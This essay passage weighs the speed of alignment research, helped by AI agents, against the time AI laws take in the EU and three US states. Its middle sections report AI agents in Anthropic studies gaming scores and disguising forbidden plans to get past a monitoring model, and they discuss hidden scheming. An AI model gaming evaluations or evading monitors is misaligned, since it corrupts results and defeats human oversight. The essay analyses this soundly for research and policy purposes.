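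Horizon's intake is much smaller than that of MATS, which now runs three cohorts a year. But its fellows already have expertise in a subject, and they learn how government works by doing a job there. A fellow in a congressional office can explain a technical problem to a legislator or help improve a bill long before the placement ends. Horizon also runs a nine-month career program with mentors. A participant quoted in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) had expected moving into policy to take years but did it within months. This shows that a fast move is possible, though a testimonial in an advertisement isn't evidence of what usually happens.

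Policy staff face a similar serial problem. Much of what they need to know, such as which official to approach and when a proposal has a chance, comes from experience in government. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. Although more staff can work on more bills at once, they can't change the order in which a legislature holds hearings and votes.

### Can experienced people switch faster?

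On skills alone, experienced people should have a large advantage. A lawyer who has spent fifteen years drafting regulations needs to learn about AI but already knows how government works, which a machine learning graduate who wants to regulate AI would have to learn. The advantage is even clearer in computer security, because Hobbhahn's plan requires companies to protect their models from theft, and security engineers already know much of what that involves.

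In practice, hiring uses up much of this advantage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. Employers had difficulties too. A single post drew 670 applications, and some résumés matched the job description too perfectly to be genuine.

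With a three-year median timeline, eight months of interviews reduces the chance that a person's later work will finish in time by about 14 percent. Employers could recover much of this time without any advance in alignment, for example by setting a deadline for each decision or by making an offer to the first candidate who meets all the requirements. They have reason to be cautious, since a bad hire takes up the time of senior people, who are already scarce. But an employer that believes powerful AI is three years away should also count what it loses by leaving a job empty for eight months.

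Some employers may also be rejecting skills they need. The people MATS interviewed said the main gap among candidates for governance jobs was direct government experience combined with policy knowledge. Yet one person who has worked in public health for over twenty years, mostly in government, has heard from several people in AI safety that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound to fit in.

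AI companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety methods into products, since these engineers already know the company's systems and standards. A company that decided safety was urgent could reassign some of its best engineers to this work within weeks, much faster than a fellowship could train new people. Companies can also move staff off safety work just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Superalignment team.

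## Alignment research done by AI agents

If AI agents can do alignment research, the slow training of human researchers matters less, and agents will do more of the work as powerful AI gets closer. A company can start hundreds of agents in a day, but it can reassign only the engineers it already has. Agents might also cut a year of experiments to weeks, but they can't speed up a parliament's votes that much. Their potential to do research is the best reason to think that short timelines, such as a median of three years until powerful AI, count less against research than against legislation.

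In automated alignment research, AI agents propose, run and assess the experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team made this its goal in 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic published two studies of how well agents can do it.

### Nine agents and the weak-to-strong problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first study, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which appeared in April. It examined a problem that OpenAI's team had posed in 2023, which is how much of the gap between a weak model and a strong one the strong model can recover when the weak one teaches it. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

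The agents shared their findings on a forum and could send any method to a server for a score. They did best when each began from a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the humans had. A fixed workflow also hurt their results, because agents without one ran small tests of an idea before committing to larger ones.

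The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on math problems but only 47 percent on coding, and the second best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was only one trial of one method, but Anthropic also observed that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

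Some agents also tried to game the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether a piece of code was correct, but it ran the code instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

### Ten alignment failures, five agents each

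The second study gave agents a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that existing tests can measure. They included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model, for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. An agent repeated these steps:

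1. It read a survey of earlier research, written by four other agents, and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, such as the bans on using test questions and on copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
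5. A separate program scored the new model and posted the result for the other agents.

On each test, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. The weak-to-strong experiments also measured the share of a gap closed, but they defined the gap differently.

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one test and 5 percent on another has an ordinary average of 42.5 percent but a geometric mean of 20 percent.

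The agents made progress on all ten faults. According to Anthropic, the best method for each closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new situations and talks to the model being tested for several turns.

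The trained models may have lost some general ability. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged it, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 points. On a test of following instructions, the chosen models scored lower for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but chance alone would be unlikely to lower all ten scores. A company would care about such a loss, since following instructions is much of what customers pay for.

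A monitor examined all 1,601 attempts afterwards and flagged 39 (2.4 percent) as cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but some agents had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the chosen methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues do not think their agents were trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that are.

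They also had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap on all ten faults together. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full training, closed 72 percent. The comparison favors the agent because it worked directly toward a high score on this audit, while Anthropic's training has to cover many faults the audit leaves out. Still, only four months earlier, an agent's method had made no measurable difference to a production model.

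The later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The change is fair, since the agents worked only on faults that people had already identified and learned to measure.

### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods. Each had published on at least one of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the research team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way.

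For all seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, not counting the chips used for training, and one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Few human researchers would expect their first idea to work unchanged. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both helped and passed the check on general ability, which made the agents' task easy. For the other four, the task took the agents 8.6 hours on average.

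Choosing the best of 150 results also makes the agents look better than they are. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The unseen tests and the Petri audits show that the improvement was not all luck, but the size of the agents' lead is uncertain. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 percent on average, but Anthropic put the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

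The researchers suggest a division of labor in which people build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. If that works, the scarce skill is judging experiments, and having ideas matters less. Most of the agents' ideas were not new. For the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

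### Work that no test can score

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why success on measurable faults may not extend to the rest of alignment. The team includes Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have a clear standard of success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgment is the only check and is systematically wrong.

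The most important example is deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first confirm that one generation of agents has no hidden aims. Those agents help study the next generation, which helps study the one after, and at each step someone must combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model would betray people given a real chance, because letting it try could be catastrophic. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal.

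Reviewers must also judge how much the results depend on one another. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and agents produce ten papers, each with results that are twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds only 2 to 1. A reviewer who missed the shared assumption would then put the chance of scheming at 0.1 percent instead of 33 percent, even if each paper were sound on its own terms.

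Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, for several reasons:

- Training on people's approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make strange mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
- Copies of one model tend to be wrong in the same way.
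- Agents write more than people can review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

In most sciences, later work would expose errors in the agents' research. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether", then gave up the idea after experiments counted against it and Einstein's theory did without it. But a developer that wrongly decides a powerful model is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake. This problem can arise without sabotage by the agents, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as a separate danger.

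They explain how automated research could go wrong but don't estimate how often it would. Even if they are right, progress on crisp problems might help with fuzzy ones, which is partly why Wen and colleagues chose the weak-to-strong problem. A method that lets a strong model learn well from a weak teacher could help people train agents on work that people are bad at judging. But someone would still have to decide whether the method had worked on the fuzzy tasks, which the 97 percent score does not measure.

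Even measurable faults may become slower to fix. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. In more capable models, some faults may appear only occasionally, and only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get.

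### Faster progress toward powerful AI

The same kinds of agents already help AI companies make their models more capable. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. These tasks would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

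METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how AI affected the company's overall progress. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the old rate on an index of many tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

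This is good evidence of faster progress but poor evidence of exactly how much faster. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

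Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning level, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so, because of what it expected from future models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's findings moved many people toward shorter timelines.

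Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the study, thinks that doubled progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She reasons that models improve because companies use more chips and because researchers find better methods. If both used to contribute equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, researchers must now find better methods about three times as fast to double total progress. That takes both labor and chips for experiments. If progress on methods depends on the square root of each, tripling it with the same chips takes nine times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is that researchers now work as if they had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic employees have informally estimated a gain of about twelve times.

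### A race between two rates

If agents speed up work on AI's abilities as well as work on alignment, the window shrinks while the research accelerates. Suppose that at the old pace the median wait for powerful AI would be three years, and that progress then doubles, so the median falls to a year and a half. The formula from the first section gives these chances of finishing in time:

| Work | Time it now takes | Chance of finishing in time |
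|---|---|---|
| Five-year research program, no faster than before | 5 years | 10% |
| The same program, twice as fast | 2.5 years | 31% |
| The same program, four times as fast | 1.25 years | 56% |
| The same program, with half the work four times as fast and half no faster | 3.1 years | 24% |
| Three-year law, no faster than before | 3 years | 25% |

At the old pace, the research had a 31 percent chance of being ready in time and the law had a 50 percent chance. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and progress toward powerful AI, the research stays at 31 percent while the law drops to 25. The original argument for research over law was missing the premise that research will be ready sooner, and automation can supply it.

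Alignment research gains only if it speeds up more than AI progress as a whole, and any part that agents cannot shorten limits how much it can speed up. In the example where half the work is no faster, even agents that did the other half instantly would only bring the chance back to 31 percent. The slow half might include testing an agent over weeks of use and the human judgments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Someone whose three-year forecast already allows for faster progress should not halve it again, but it still matters whether alignment research speeds up more than AI progress as a whole.

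Relying on agents also leaves much of the work until the end. If their output doubles every six months, they will do about half of a three-year program in its last six months. Some researchers welcome this and want to have tests, data and plans ready for the best agents. But if powerful AI arrives six months early, about half of the program's work won't get done. A company also has to recognize when its agents are good enough to help but not yet too capable to control, and it could easily miss that moment.

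### Handing unfinished research to AI

The plans in the section on deadlines postponed deeper theory because people would not finish it in time. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) argues that people should work on it anyway. A future AI can learn what to study from an unfinished line of research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which questions matter. So human work could be useful even if humans alone would need decades to make it practical.

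The argument works even for someone certain that powerful AI is three years away. Nesov applies it mainly to decision theory and the theory of ideal agents, and less to interpretability, which may be useful soon. People can direct an AI better in a field they already understand, so there is reason to make as much progress as possible before AI agents take over the research.

Many commenters were unconvinced. Some thought that nobody could yet trust an AI able to finish the research. If so, people could give the AI a half-written theory as instructions, but it would not give the AI any reason to follow them honestly. The objection is weaker for an AI that is good at research but has no hidden aims, though people would still need to check its work.

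Others stressed what the researchers could be doing instead. One commenter agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines cut the value of such work by a factor of ten, because researchers could spend the same hours monitoring current models or working on policy. A mistaken theory might also mislead AI agents. The commenter suspected that theorists like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do. That may be true of some, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

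The most practical objection is about computing power. Agents will pursue a line of research only if whoever controls them gives it enough chips, and company leaders may not respect the theory behind it. One commenter concluded that researchers should work on their credibility as well as their ideas. Another replied that anyone can use the best public models, so researchers need no permission from a company. But companies might stop selling their strongest models, or use most of their chips themselves. And if progress is fast enough, a 90-day delay in releasing models to the public could leave outsiders with much weaker agents.

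Evidence about cost supports both sides. Running five agents like those in the study by Chen and colleagues for a full day would cost about $480, which a small nonprofit can afford. By contrast, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, ten times the labor with the same number of chips makes research about 3.2 times as fast, while four times the labor with four times the chips makes it four times as fast. An alignment team with many agents and few chips could therefore fall behind a capabilities team with plenty of both. OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

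Chen and colleagues' results partly test Nesov's claim. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well, over 30 runs, as agents that chose their own direction in another 30. All of these agents had read the survey of earlier research. In a single trial without the survey, agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4, though the difference may be chance. If it is real, past human research helped the agents even though advice about where to start did not. This suggests that a theorist should leave behind clear, readable results and worry less about telling agents which ones to pursue.

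How much human work matters also depends on how it combines with the agents' work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, another post on the forum, describes two possibilities. If the contributions add up, and humans supply 10 units of research while AI will supply 1,000, one more human unit raises the total by 0.1 percent. If human understanding multiplies what AI can contribute, because people have to direct it and judge the results, the same extra unit raises the total by 10 percent. Work on measurable faults seems closer to the first case, and work that relies on the judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues seems closer to the second. One commenter recommended working on ways to supervise AI, since these would help with everyone's research problem, while expertise in one problem helps only with that problem.

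### Putting off engineering

If AI agents will soon write most research code, a researcher could do the thinking first and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until later. Some alignment researchers make this argument without relying on any view about when powerful AI will arrive. They compare postponing these projects to delaying an interstellar launch, since a probe launched in 2040 with a better engine could overtake one launched in 2025.

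Waiting saves labor, but it usually doesn't produce the result sooner. If coding time halves each year, a project that takes eight months of coding today will take four months a year from now. A researcher who waits a year to start would then finish sixteen months from now instead of eight. Someone whose median AI timeline is three years should therefore not postpone an urgent safeguard until it takes less work.

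The argument works better for a person with several projects. Suppose one project needs six months of thinking and another needs six months of coding. If the thinking comes first, the coding starts six months later and takes about 4.2 months with better agents, so both projects take 10.2 months instead of 12. This assumes that thinking does not also get faster and that agents will be good at the coding required. OpenAI's agents are still poor at some of the hardest engineering, so waiting for them may save less time than a researcher expects.

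Some work gains little from waiting. One of Nesov's commenters gave the example of aging research, where AI could quickly analyze decades of measurements, but only if someone had already collected them. Research meant to change what other people do should also start early, because those people need time to read it and change their plans.

### Which parts of lawmaking can AI speed up?

Lawmakers can use agents too. An agent can compare a bill with existing laws, find contradictions, draft alternative wordings and summarize thousands of public comments. It can explain a technical report to a legislator whose office has no AI specialist. Faster research would also help when a law depends on a reliable test that doesn't exist yet, as with the interpretability audits that Amodei thought too immature to require.

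Other steps in legislation take time because people have to agree. Legislators bargain over who bears the costs, committees hold hearings, and a majority has to vote for the bill. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to most draft European Union laws, and companies usually get time to comply before a new duty applies. An AI agent might suggest a new compromise, but it cannot consent on anyone's behalf. Opponents of a bill can also use AI to slow the process by producing more amendments and objections than staff can read. One reply in the discussion of additive and multiplicative research listed policy among the problems that will be hard to accelerate with AI.

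A law that takes three years, including six months of drafting and analysis, would take 2.55 years if agents did that work ten times faster. With a median wait of a year and a half, its chance of binding in time would rise from 25 to 31 percent. The five-year research program has the same chance at double speed, so even a modest gain in drafting could matter.

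## How long AI laws have taken: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

The three years that the earlier calculations allowed for a law were only an illustration. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and the first binding duty came 11 to 23 months after the first bill. The European Union took more than four years, about as long as human feedback took to become the default in OpenAI's product.

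| Law | First proposal | Signature | First duties specific to the most capable models | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 (February 2024 if SB 1047 counts) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months (23 months) |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 21 months |
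| Illinois, SB 315 | 3 February 2026, as SB 3312 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits 1 January 2028 | 11 months; 23 months |

The New York and Illinois duties are still a few weeks away, so those lead times assume that nobody postpones them.

### The EU AI Act

In the EU, the Commission drafts a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments meet, must then agree on the text. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the governments settled their position on 6 December 2022, and they reached a deal with Parliament a year later, after three days of talks. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* gives 13 June 2024 as the date of the formal signing. The Act entered into force on 1 August.

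The EU's AI Act required almost nothing at first. Bans on a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission when they are building one, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of human control. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

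The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, five years and four months after the AI Act was proposed (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first real test of the rules. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

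These figures somewhat overstate how long the European Union took to regulate the most capable models. The 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Negotiators added such rules to the bill while it was still under discussion, and the duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" AI have been delayed. This category includes systems for sensitive purposes, such as biometric identification, and systems built into products such as toys and lifts. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. The later date is more than seven years after the Act was first proposed.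 The regulation attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and to governments being slow to set up national authorities. The dates for the duties on the most advanced models did not change.

The postponement was itself a law, which took about eight months. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) compares the final text with the Commission's proposal from the previous November. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. So EU institutions can legislate within a year when the changes are narrow and a deadline is close.

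### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and declare that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Technology trade groups opposed it. The legislature passed an amended version in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

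Wiener tried again with SB 53, which was introduced on 7 January 2025 (BillTrack50, *CA SB53*, 2025). The Senate held its final vote, 29 to 8, on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, the law that passed. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also share risk assessments with the state, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

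SB 53 took just under 12 months from introduction to binding duty, or about 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047. The longer figure is the better guide for someone starting a campaign from nothing, because the fight over SB 1047 laid much of the groundwork for SB 53. Neither figure applies to the duty Wiener first wanted, which was to establish that a model is safe before release. After two years and ten months, California still has no such duty.

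### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature moved faster than California's, but its governor took longer to act. BillTrack50 (2025) dates the state's page for the Senate version of the RAISE Act to 27 March 2025, and both chambers passed the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

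The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the changes replaced the whole text. The final version drops a ban, included in the version that passed in June, on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks much like California's and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

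Illinois was the fastest. State senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), on 3 February 2026, but it stalled in committee. On 11 May she filed a new AI text as an amendment that replaced all of a different bill, SB 315. That bill had started in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*.

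According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the new text on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0. The new text took sixteen days to pass both chambers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Counting from SB 315's official filing date gives a lead time of 23 months to the first duty, but the bill had nothing to do with AI for more than 15 of those months.

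The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in two steps. From January 2027, large developers must register with the state, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and regularly submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From January 2028, they must also publish a framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor each year to check that they comply. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

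### Where the time goes

The four laws lost time at different stages. This table gives the approximate number of months for each:

| Stage | EU | California (SB 53) | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal to final vote | 37 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Final vote to signature of the final text | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Signature to first duty on the most capable models | 14 | 3 | 9 | 6 (18 for frameworks and audits) |

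The nine months between New York's vote and signature include the second round of legislation. California's column leaves out the veto, which delayed legislation by about a year.

Most drafting happens before the first proposal, so the table doesn't include it. EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, six months before the Commission published one. A state that copies another state's law can skip most of the drafting. In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes Illinois's law as largely modeled on California's and New York's, apart from the audits.

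Copying another state's law also reduces the bargaining needed to pass one. Developers, legislators and two governors had already fought over which companies to cover and what counts as an incident, and by 2026 Illinois could use the answers. This probably explains more of its speed than the time saved on drafting does. The Democratic speaker and the Republican leader of the Illinois House both sponsored the bill, and committees in both chambers approved it without any votes against. A state cannot save time this way if it legislates first or wants something other states have not tried.

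Hearings, votes and signatures have to happen one after another, but legislatures can shorten the gaps between them. The Illinois House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its procedural rules, and the committee approved the bill the next day. The EU took nearly eight months to turn a political deal on the AI Act into a law in force, but less than three months to do the same for the postponement. A finished text helps most when legislatures are moving this quickly, because supporters can use an opportunity that may last only weeks.

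The longest stage in Illinois is now the wait between the governor's signature and the first legal duty. Almost 18 of the nearly 20 months between the filing of the AI text and the first audits come after the signature. Some of this wait looks unnecessary, because large developers have had to publish frameworks under California's law since January 2026, and Illinois could have required the same documents much sooner. But auditors may need the time, because they must have experience with the safety of the most advanced models and no financial interest in the company they examine, and few organizations meet both conditions.

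Standards caused the EU's worst delays. A rule that a system must be accurate and robust means little until someone specifies how to test it, so slow technical work holds up the law, as Amodei feared for interpretability. The EU avoided much of this for the most advanced models by using a code of practice, which companies could sign before enforcement began. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 discussing with developers how they assess and reduce risks. So this part of the Act had some effect before anyone could be fined under it.

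An enforcer also needs staff. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts to do its job "within reasonable timeframes", which suggests that legislators were worried about staffing. New York and Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering their laws. In New York the money pays for a new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governments can hire before their powers begin, as the AI Office did, but they need some of the same scarce people as AI companies and safety organizations.

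### Rules that take effect in days

Governments can act much faster when they don't need a new law. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced limits on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules took effect in stages over the next two weeks. That speed depended on a law Congress had passed in 2018 giving the department the necessary powers, much as Constitutional AI depended on years of work on human feedback.

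The chip rules had to be revised repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed new chips that stayed just within the limits, and the department tightened the rules a year later. A president can also loosen such controls without approval from Congress. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, was almost as quick but much less durable. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the largest models report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. American developers then had no comparable duty until California's law took effect almost a year later. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations,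 and all three states use the same threshold.

The simple model from the first section can show what durability is worth. Suppose that a rule helps only if it is in force when powerful AI arrives. If it takes *L* years to bind and then lasts *D* years, and the median wait for powerful AI is *M* years, the chance that it will be in force at the right moment is

2^(−*L*/*M*) − 2^(−(*L*+*D*)/*M*).

The reporting duty in Biden's order became binding after three months and lasted about a year. If the median estimate for the arrival of powerful AI is three years away, a rule like that has a 19 percent chance of being in force when it arrives, compared with 63 percent for a law that takes two years to become binding and then stays. With a one-year median, the chances are 42 percent for the order and 25 percent for the law. Durability therefore matters much more to someone who expects powerful AI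 in about three years than to someone who expects it next year. A government could also issue an order to cover the time until a law takes effect.

The state laws are harder to undo than an executive order, but the federal government can still challenge them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois went ahead with its own law the following summer.

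Having similar laws in several states gives some protection, because a court or legislature that removes one leaves the others in place. Dougherty (2026) cites an estimate by legislators that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI. Developers release the same models across the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Congress could still override all three at once. The Illinois law lets developers comply by meeting federal rules instead, if those rules are at least about as strict, including on audits.

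### Are the fast laws too weak to matter?

The state laws passed quickly partly because they require little. None of them requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, or limits how much risk a model may pose. In Illinois, the company chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, and it can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, but a company could do both with a plan that wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Incident reporting also has gaps, since losing control of a model counts as an incident in its own right only if someone is killed or injured.

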